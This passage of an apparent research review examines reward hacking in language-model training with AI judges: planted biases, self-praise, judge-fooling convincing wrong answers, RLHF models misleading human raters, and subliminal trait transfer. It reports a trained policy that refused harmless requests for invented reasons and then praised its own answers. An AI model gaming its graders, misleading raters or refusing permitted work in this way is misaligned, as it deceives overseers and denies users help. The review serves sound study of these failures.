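Other studies choose different models as training and reference judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains policies with Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and uses GPT-OSS-120B, the Scale AI team's strong training judge, as the reference judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same reference judge and found severe hacking in policies trained on judges that don't reason before scoring. When the training judges did reason, the reference judge's scores rose along with theirs, though a stronger judge can also be fooled.

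### Where the cheap judge was too generous

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge had credited a criterion and the whole panel had rejected it, and had GPT-5.4 explain each failure. Nearly all fell into three types. One of their sample criteria requires an answer to state that in pregnancy plasma volume increases more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood. A judge could wrongly accept an answer to it in any of these ways:

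- The answer mentions the plasma but not the dilution, and the judge gives full credit for half the criterion (36 per cent of cases).
- The answer mentions only that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge supplies the missing explanation itself (35 per cent).
- The answer discusses changes to the blood in general, and the judge accepts the right topic in place of the right claim (29 per cent).

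GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were almost the same for both and barely changed during training. All of the mistakes are false positives that give credit for vaguely referring to the right content, which is easier than writing the content itself. Since GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, its explanations aren't an independent check on the panel's verdicts.

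### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Three frontier models grading every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They call it the self-internalisation gap, and it works as follows. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers. Compute how probable each answer is, per token, when the policy sees the rubric, and again when it sees only the question. The gap is

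$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell_{\text{cond}}(o)\big]$$

where $o$ is an answer written with the rubric in view, and $\ell_{\text{cond}}$ and $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$ are its average log-probabilities per token with and without the rubric. If these are −0.7 and −1.0, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the policy, given only the question, would write much what it writes with the criteria in front of it.

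Across the four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the cheap judge, the gap peaked in mid-training, at about the same point as the panel's score, and then stalled or reversed, while the training reward was still at or near its highest at the end. The training judge isn't used to compute the gap, which is probably why its errors don't inflate the gap.

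The method depends on the policy writing good answers when it has the rubric, and it did. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could read the criteria, about twice what any policy trained on the cheap judge scored without them. This gap is less surprising than it sounds, because many criteria state the fact that the answer should contain.

Stopping when the gap peaked would have improved the panel's score only slightly. In the medical runs with the cheap judge, across the three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lowered the panel's score by between 0.45 and 1.81 per cent, while choosing the one where the gap peaked lowered it by at most 0.13 per cent. The gap also measures closeness to what the rubric elicits, so it can't detect a fault in the rubric.

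### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

The panel models graded the final answers of the medical policy trained on the strong judge in two ways. With the rubric, they compared its answers with the original model's, criterion by criterion. Without the rubric, they rated both models' answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. On the 432 of 500 prompts where neither method produced a tie, the trained model won 373 times with the rubric, but the original model won 355 times without it.

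| Rubric-free rating (1–7) | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight is for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Under 9 per cent is for avoiding faults, such as false statements. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Safety disclaimers rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, and answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

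The same thing happened on HealthBench, where criteria that check for the absence of something carry 22.5 per cent of the rubrics' weight, but the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. Training with a stronger judge roughly halved the fall in medicine and cut it by about four-fifths in science, but the rubric-free ratings did not favour the trained model in any run.

The rubric-free ratings may also be biased against the trained model, whose answers nearly tripled in length. Under the rating instructions, a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and the scale for factual correctness counts errors instead of measuring their rate. For the same prompts over the course of training, meeting more presence criteria was correlated with more false claims (0.20) but not with a higher share of false claims (−0.01). So the trained model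 probably made more mistakes because it said more, not because its claims were less accurate. More false statements are still worse for a patient reading the answer, but this experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the original model, as the judges did.

As in the chest-pain example, the policy went wrong even though the judge made few errors. The rubric rewarded coverage and barely penalized padding or mistakes. Adding more criteria of the same kind would broaden the feedback but make the problem worse.

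### Which planted biases a policy picks up

Natural biases come mixed together, so the Scale AI runs can't show how a policy finds a particular one. Wang and colleagues isolated single biases in a planted-bias experiment, which Gupta and Joshi include in their review. They scored each answer with an ordinary rubric judge, used a second judge to detect one planted feature, and added half a point to the reward if the feature was present. The ordinary judge's score served as the reference.

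They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on following instructions and answering health questions, and planted four preferences in each task: for specific words, phrases of blessing, answers that praise themselves, and a particular output format. The policy learned to exploit the words and the self-praise on both tasks, the format only when following instructions, and the blessings only on health questions. No hacking appeared in the other two runs, they suspect because the policy rarely produced the rewarded feature.

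For each run, they also computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. It compares how often the feature appeared in good answers and in poor ones. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Specific words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
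| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Specific words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature the judge favored was already associated with good answers. The odds ratio resembles the conditional advantage of Egashira and colleagues. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but a short run could end before a bias such as self-praise appears, making the judge look harmless.

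Once a policy found a bias, it usually exploited it quickly. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40 points within 100 steps. The format run was slower. Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66 per cent of the time when asked directly, compared with 95 to 100 per cent for the other features. A more capable policy might not have had this difficulty.

Among the planted biases, self-praise lowered HealthBench scores the most. The untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The score was 44.4 with the word preference, 43.2 with blessings and 36.1 with self-praise, which is below the untrained model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy from the instruction task scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and the cleanly trained policy's 8.5. Wang and colleagues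 suspect that this evaluator favors some of the same patterns. If so, this is an example of a shared bias that re-grading can't detect.

They also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs. It sees the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the reference score, and it compares early and late answers. Its best version estimated when hacking began in all six runs, and was off by 4 to 16 steps in five of them and by 82 in the format run. Simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed three of the six entirely. Each run had only one planted bias. All of them contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

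### Self-preference in training

Self-praise, where a policy writes "this is a thorough answer", differs from self-preference, where a judge favours text that it or a closely related model wrote. If training can pull a policy towards its judge's own style, the policy's answers should become more like the judge's, and the judge's scores should rise faster than those of judges from other model families. A search of the literature found no training study that shows this.

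The evidence comes from judges grading fixed answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) sums up the research since 2024 as showing a small effect that varies between models and comes mostly from style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also found the effect in medical judging. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of it, and removing the rubric didn't weaken it.

The closest evidence of a growing self-preference comes from *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), in which language models criticised and rewrote their own answers for up to ten rounds. Their ratings of their own work rose much faster than its actual quality, and the bias grew over the rounds. The models' weights never changed, so the result shows only that a model can drift towards its own taste when it is both author and judge. To test for this drift in training, researchers could train copies of one policy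 on judges from different families and have outside judges measure whether each copy moves towards its own judge's style.

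## Policies tested against hidden answers and human raters

Because re-grading misses any error that the two judges share, catching such errors takes an answer key or a person.

### When the stronger judge is fooled too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale University, policies learned to exploit shared errors of this kind. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, as they had learned to do from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the small judges' scores and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

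Most policies ended near the maximum score from their own judge. With judges that didn't reason, the score GPT-OSS-120B gave the policy rose at first and then fell. A bigger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but the score still fell even with a 14-billion-parameter judge, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for each prompt prevented this. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-120B's score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply.

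The judges' agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed answers didn't predict this difference. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9.

The researchers then read more than a hundred answers from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the smaller reasoning judge. The policy had stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests for invented reasons and then claimed that its answers were good, and GPT-OSS-120B gave these answers high scores. The judge's instructions already warned against manipulative answers, and stronger warnings didn't help.

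These answers also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. In the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy scored 89.6 per cent on this part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2, but only 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's harder general prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the harder prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. It also relied on manipulative text.

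One explanation is that the small judge had copied GPT-OSS-120B's blind spots along with its way of reasoning, so the same answers fooled both. This fits the results for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained without the copied reasoning, which agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost as often (85.1), but the GPT-OSS-120B scores of policies trained on it fell in the usual way. The study more hopefully suggests that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning may be critical to making the judge effective. It had no human raters or answer key to decide between the two readings. The policies that started from Qwen models also didn't do as well on Arena-Hard.

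### A model trained on its own verdicts

School maths avoids this problem because the answer key doesn't depend on any judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had the small model Qwen3-4B write four answers to each training question and then judge them without a reference answer. DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then made the accepted answers more likely. Zhou used the answer key only to audit the results.

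On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that was correct stayed at about 0.20. In a control experiment, Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with the answer key. The judge's pass rate then stayed flat and accuracy rose by 0.03, so the inflated pass rate came from the judge's verdicts and not from DPO.

The answers had also changed in ways that made the judge more likely to accept wrong ones. Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade wrong answers to a subset of 128 questions, from before and after training. It accepted 65 per cent of the earlier answers and 89 per cent of the later ones. The later answers it accepted had clean layout and faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than the earlier ones it accepted, so the usual bias towards length doesn't explain the increase.

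Other judges accepted more of the wrong answers too. These are the shares they accepted in one of the three training runs:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The last row gives results for a panel that passes an answer only if all three judges do. If their errors were independent, the panel would have passed about 47 per cent of the wrong answers after training. It passed 55 per cent, and the average over all three runs was 65 per cent. Llama's rate rose least, so the judges share only part of the weakness.

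Training the policy on the panel's verdict raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41 to 73 per cent. It also raised the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, from 56 to 85 per cent. Accuracy didn't change.

### How large the gap can get

Zhou offers a bound on the gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy. With $p$ for accuracy, $a$ for the false-positive rate and $b$ for the false-negative rate,

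$$\text{gap} = (1-p)\,a - p\,b \;\le\; 1-p$$

A policy that is right 20 per cent of the time can't be overrated by more than 80 percentage points. In this form the bound follows from arithmetic, because no pass rate can exceed 100 per cent, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. The measurements of how close training comes to the limit are more informative. In the main experiment the overrating reached 73.5 points, against a limit of 79.1.

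That experiment was designed to make errors likely. The policy had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy near 20 per cent on problems it could mostly solve. When it could reason, it started at 84 per cent on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the model was mostly right and the judge slightly underrated it. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the policy usually fails, many of which developers would want to train on.

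### Committing to an answer first

Zhou then tried to fix the judge. Telling it to solve the problem independently, and to reject the answer if unsure, left the false-positive rate at 0.719 on the 128-question subset. In a second version, the judge could still see the policy's answer but had to write down its own before comparing them. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012, with roughly one of about ninety wrong answers accepted.

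The second version works because it changes what the verdict depends on. A judge that reads a solution and then gives a verdict can be swayed by how the solution looks. Once the judge has written "42", the verdict is a comparison of two numbers, and tidy working beside a wrong number doesn't make it match. A wrong answer passes only if the judge has made the same mistake. If the judge reaches its answer independently, this gives a second bound:

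$$a \;\le\; 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the share of these problems that the judge solves correctly. Qwen3-4B solved 93 per cent, so an independent judge could accept at most 7 per cent of wrong answers. The rate of 0.719 is ten times that, which means the judge told to solve the problem wasn't deciding on the basis of an independent solution. Zhou's term for this is anchoring.

Extra calculation may explain part of the improvement. The standard reply format put the score before the explanation and limited the reply to 256 tokens, so a judge told to recompute may have had little room to do so before it gave a score. Writing an answer first makes the judge do the calculation. A judge that solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer did about equally well, accepting 1 per cent of wrong answers and 97 per cent of right ones.

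When used as a training reward, this blind-solving check accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

Commit-first judging, however, gives up the detailed feedback and broad coverage that make judges attractive, because it returns only a pass or a fail and needs a final answer that a program can match. The same model scored 20 per cent as the policy, where it answered without reasoning, and 93 per cent as the solver. A developer who has such a solver can use it to write an answer key, and commit-first judging in effect does this one question at a time. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work.

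The judge also has to be able to do the task. In a programming test, Zhou sampled 16 programs per problem and kept the one the judge rated highest. Having the judge commit to its own solution first cut the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it widened the gap from 0.588 to 0.637.

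All of this work is by one author and uses models of at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on school maths. Several of the comparisons use only 128 questions, and training lasted two rounds of at most 96 updates each. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Which of a judge's errors reach new questions

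Zhou's policy gave convincing wrong answers to questions it had never seen in training, so it had picked up a general habit. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined which errors generalise in this way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Their 814 runs used answer keys, AI judges, and graders with errors placed by hand. They checked the policies' answers to new questions against a key and an audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Human annotators agreed with the audit on 93 per cent of the items they could settle.

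Policies learned wrong answers that their judges rewarded, but mostly did not carry them over to new questions. On training questions, the judge that trained a policy accepted its wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the policy had memorised its wrong answers one question at a time. The form of the answers did carry over. When the grader favoured long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The length of the answers may explain why Zhou's result was different. An answer of a few words leaves little room for persuasion, whereas Zhou's policy showed its working and could learn to present it convincingly.

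A judge's errors carried over most when it tended to reject correct answers to a particular type of question. The judges did this with questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Among 750 training questions, Llama answered twelve of this type correctly, and a strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98 per cent of the questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly, none of which had appeared in training. It still answered questions about present-day capitals.

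To test whether those twelve verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance copied a judge's decisions and changed only the twelve. When none of the twelve was rejected, Llama refused to answer 31 per cent of the unseen questions about former-state capitals, which reflects the grader's general strictness. It refused 85 per cent when four were rejected and 97 per cent when all twelve were. When they blocked the words "I don't know", the policy trained on the Qwen judge gave the right capital for 94 per cent of the questions it had refused. The loss did not show in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate, and training on a majority vote of five judges caused it too.

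In the planted-error experiments, when a rule rejected correct answers, policies got around it by writing those answers differently. Here, policies had to stop answering to avoid rejection.

On new questions, the policies showed far less of the judges' knowledge than of their doubts. Training with an answer key, or with Sonnet as the judge, corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than training with no outside knowledge. To train without outside knowledge, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key, and otherwise only "I don't know" was rewarded. Policies trained this way came within 0.2 points, on a scale of 100, of those trained on the real answer key, and refused only about one in ten of the questions about former-state capitals they had known. The method depends on how well the model's confidence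 tracks its accuracy, and it fell 3.4 points short in one of six settings, where the model was overconfident. The study covers only short factual answers and small models, and Yue and Vance couldn't settle whether the same thing happens in open-ended writing.

### Human raters

A person usually makes the final check on open-ended writing, but training can also make a model better at convincing people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training. In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a model trained on human judgements. In the second, another small model wrote programs and was rewarded when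 they passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people check code.

The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the answers, with bonuses for being right. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten. The last two columns show how often they accepted a wrong answer, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

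| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, raters ended up wrong on 58.5 per cent of questions, worse than guessing at random between the two options. After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code, and its wrong programs often passed every test the raters ran. Models trained on the true answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

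Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading experiment gave the model little chance to answer correctly. The software cut each story to about 480 tokens, and by GPT-4o's estimate 86 to 88 per cent of the cut versions no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so training could reward only how the argument sounded. In their rerun, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

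They then repeated the reading experiment, using the reward model trained on general preferences, but supplied the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. This is strong evidence that the reading result depended on the set-up. In their summary they attribute the result entirely to the missing text, which their own control run doesn't support. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance, yet they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stalls would not count as reward hacking under this definition, although that is close to what Wen and colleagues had reported.

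*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. They still describe the effect as unintended.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so their work doesn't show whether the repaired model would still mislead people. They also did little to re-examine the programming experiment. The software had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if that explained most of the effect. The programming experiment is therefore the better remaining evidence. Its reward was one bit of feedback, a pass or fail on two tests, and involved no AI judge.

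Human raters also found few errors in an AI judge's grading of a policy it had helped train. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to improve factual recall, human annotators graded 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. They agreed with the training judge, Qwen2.5-72B, on 95 of the later answers. For most of the judges tested, agreement was higher after training than before. The paper suggests that trained models give more definite answers, which are easier to grade. The grading prompt follows that of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with known answers, so the judge probably had a reference answer for each question.

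## Labels, scores, steps and tokens compared as carriers of error

If richer feedback passed on more of a judge's errors, the safest feedback would be a single choice between two answers. Two studies of this narrow feedback test the idea with an extreme kind of error, a preference that is unrelated to the task and not visible in the training data.

### One preference per pair

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model with a quirk, such as a fondness for one animal, can pass it to another model through number sequences, which they called subliminal learning. The quirky model wrote the training data, so every number could carry a little of the quirk. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues prevented this by having the student model write all the data and giving the quirk only to the judge.

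The student, Qwen 2.5 7B, received a few numbers and continued the sequence five times. The judge was another copy of the same model. For each sequence $c$, the researchers computed how much more probable it became when a system prompt told the judge that it loved cats:

$$\Delta s(c) = \log p_{\text{judge}}(c \mid \text{cat prompt}) - \log p_{\text{judge}}(c \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

The sequence with the largest difference became the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer. After DPO training on up to 30,000 such pairs, the student answered 50 differently worded questions asking it to pick its favourite animal from a list of five. A control student trained on pairs chosen with the neutral prompt alone. Another student trained on the cat pairs with the labels swapped, which should push it away from cats. The table shows the change in each student's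 preference for the animal relative to the control, apparently in percentage points.

| Animal | Original labels | Swapped labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

Students trained on text that an animal-loving model had written shifted by 6.5 points for cats, 1.4 for lions and 4.6 for pandas. Labels therefore had nearly as large an effect as text for cats, a much larger one for lions and almost none for pandas. In a second round of training, the gap shrank for all three animals with DPO. The growth that Magistrali and colleagues report for the second round holds for plain fine-tuning on the preferred sequences, where the effects were small (the gap for cats rose from 1.2 to 1.9 points).

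The researchers describe the labels as a channel of one bit per comparison, though strictly, picking a best and a worst sequence out of five allows 20 outcomes, or up to 4.3 bits. More importantly, their subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts have in common and leaves only the effect of the cat prompt, which an ordinary judge doesn't report.

They also tried a judge that read two sequences and named the one it preferred, training one student on its labels and another on the same labels swapped. If the labels carry the trait, the first student should favour the animal more than the second does on well over half of the questions. This happened on 0 per cent of questions for cats, 12 per cent for lions and 34 per cent for pandas when the judge's preference came only from a system prompt, and on 2, 84 and 62 per cent when the preference was also in its weights. So labels that a judge gives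 in text can pass on an unrelated trait, but unreliably, and for cats they had the opposite effect.

### One score per answer

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same effect in GRPO, where the policy gets one score per answer. Their students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, given a preference for one animal by a system prompt or fine-tuning. A list's reward was its log-probability under the judge. Kim and Choi did not subtract a neutral judge's score this time, so almost all of the reward reflected how typical the list looked. The animal preference accounted for only 0.4 to 4 per cent of the judges' effect.

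To detect something so small, Kim and Choi gave every run a twin with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. They measured a preference margin $B$, the log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second, averaged over 40 questions. Transfer is half the difference between the two runs' changes in this margin:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Delta B_{\text{first judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{second judge}}\big]$$

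Anything that both judges teach, such as the format of the lists, cancels out.

Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals in 48 ways, but dropped two combinations because the untrained student wrote too few valid lists. After 80 training steps, 17 of the remaining 46 showed transfer at a 5 per cent false discovery rate, so roughly one in twenty of these findings may be a fluke. In all 17, the student shifted toward the judge's preference. Six of them used number lists, which can't contain any letter of an animal's name.

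The effects were small. $S$ ranged from 0.011 to 0.082 across the 17 combinations. At 0.082, the ratio between the two names' probabilities was about 18 per cent higher in one run than in its twin. The students' actual answers hardly changed. Kim and Choi found a shift in the chosen animal in only two combinations, with weak statistical support.

Another experiment links the transfer to the judge's preference. In two combinations, both judges scored every list, and the students trained on the average of the two scores. The transfer disappeared, although the students' policies moved as far as before and their lists were just as valid.

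### Why the judge and the student must respond to the same strings

To a first approximation, one training step changes $S$ by

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_c d(c)\,k(c)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the sum runs over the lists the student wrote. The term $d(c)$ is half the difference between the advantages that the two judges give list $c$. The term $k(c)$ is the amount by which the student's preference for the first animal grows when training makes $c$ more likely. It is rarely zero, because the same weights produce number lists and animal names, so a step that makes one list more likely also shifts the probability of "elephant" a little, up or down.

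Take four lists and two possible judges, one built from the student's own model and one from another family:

| List | $k$, student's response | $d$, own-model judge | $d$, other-family judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| 4 | −3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Sum of $d \times k$ | | 2.0 | 0 |

The animal shows equally strongly in both judges' scores. The judge from the other model family has no effect because the lists it favours don't, on balance, move this student towards the animal.

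Kim and Choi found this pattern. When they replaced the judge with one from the other model family, the animal still showed in the new judge's scores in 45 of the 46 combinations. But the new judge's score differences correlated at no more than 0.12 with those of the student's own judge, and they detected no transfer in any combination. They also detected none in 16 combinations with 8-billion-parameter judges, including judges from the student's own family. The effects are so small that failing to detect transfer is weak evidence that there was none. Pooled over all 46 combinations, though, the own-model judges had a clearly larger effect than the other-family judges.

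The cues were trivial. Judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with the name of the animal in their prompt. Judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal, in an order unrelated to the animals' real sizes. Changing "You love" to "You hate" in the prompt left most of the number preference in place, so the preference depended more on the animal's name than on the attitude towards it.

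A judge can pass on ordinary biases, such as favoring long answers, without being closely related to the model it trains. In the planted-error runs, policies learned to write "Certainly" from a simple program, which shares no weights with any model.

Kim and Choi also tested how much the scores' precision mattered. In two combinations, they replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that kept only their order, and transfer didn't detectably change. The order of eight answers holds at most 15.3 bits, which is under two bits per answer. But a judge must still tell the answers apart to order them. Log-probabilities distinguish even two lists of nonsense words, while a judge marking out of ten would probably give most such lists the same mark. Kim and Choi didn't test written grades, but the results with judges that chose in text suggest that transfer would be weaker.

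They then replaced the animals with judges whose prompts said they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive. They tested twelve combinations, with 40 pairs of runs each. Transfer was reliable at the final step in six of them, but in two of those six it went against the judge's preference. The student's implied choice between two descriptions of itself followed the judge in three combinations, where it moved by at most one percentage point.

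### A score for every step

Early evidence on step feedback came from human labels. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on steps with training on final answers in school maths. Both methods produced about the same number of wrong final answers, but they differed in reasoning errors. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the best models made reasoning errors in 3.4 per cent of cases, compared with 14.0 per cent for the previous best. Reaching that level required either step labels from people or a learned reward model whose scores resembled such labels.

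When an AI judge scores each step in place of human labellers, it can make a mistake at every one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results with process reward models as mixed. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 lists these models among the team's unsuccessful attempts, partly because a policy can raise its step scores without reasoning any better.

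A policy can do this even if the judge scores every step correctly, because developers have to combine the step scores somehow. Suppose a judge scores the correctness of each step between 0 and 1, and restating the question earns 0.95 because the restatement is true:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| One wrong step | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0.2 |
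| One wrong step and ten restatements | as above, plus ten scores of 0.95 | 12.4 | 0.89 | 0.2 |

The sum rewards extra steps, as in the earlier example of a padded solution. The average is harder to inflate, but enough padding still lifts the wrong solution above the correct one. The minimum scores a solution by its worst step, so padding can't raise it.

When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, one false alarm is enough to give a correct solution a low score. If each good step has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrongly marked down, a correct four-step solution has a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and a correct twenty-step solution has a 64 per cent chance. The policy is then rewarded for packing its reasoning into fewer, longer steps, which are harder to check.

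Researchers need an accurate dense reward to separate the effect of feedback's density from the effect of its errors. Clay and colleagues built one for a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The expression factorises into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, which gives 67 pairs on one line and 51 on another, with one pair on both, so the answer is 117. An AI judge gave partial credit for reaching any of five parts of the known solution.

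The untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved the problem in 3.9 per cent of attempts. Training on right or wrong answers alone raised this to 10.2 per cent, and training on partial credit raised it to 92.2 per cent. At the starting rate, 73 per cent of GRPO groups of eight attempts would contain no correct answer, and in those groups only partial credit could teach the model anything. But the judge checked steps against one known solution, and the model was tested on the same problem it had trained on. The experiment shows how much denser feedback can help when it is correct, but not how well a judge would do without the solution.

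A dense reward can be accurate and still not match the goal. Clay and colleagues also trained models to produce a particular film quotation, using a reward based on the number of edits needed to turn the output into the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose from about 0.5 per cent to nearly 50 per cent, against 10 per cent with a pass-or-fail reward. But a version of the model that already produced the quotation fairly often did better with pass or fail, probably because a near miss earned almost the full dense reward. A program counts the edits exactly, so this shortfall comes from what the reward measures rather than from scoring errors.

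### A grade for every token

On-policy distillation can produce large gains. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), it raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on six maths benchmarks from 25.0 to 42.9 per cent. The 4-billion-parameter teacher scored 62.0 per cent. Since the teacher is also a judge, the student may learn its errors along with its skill.

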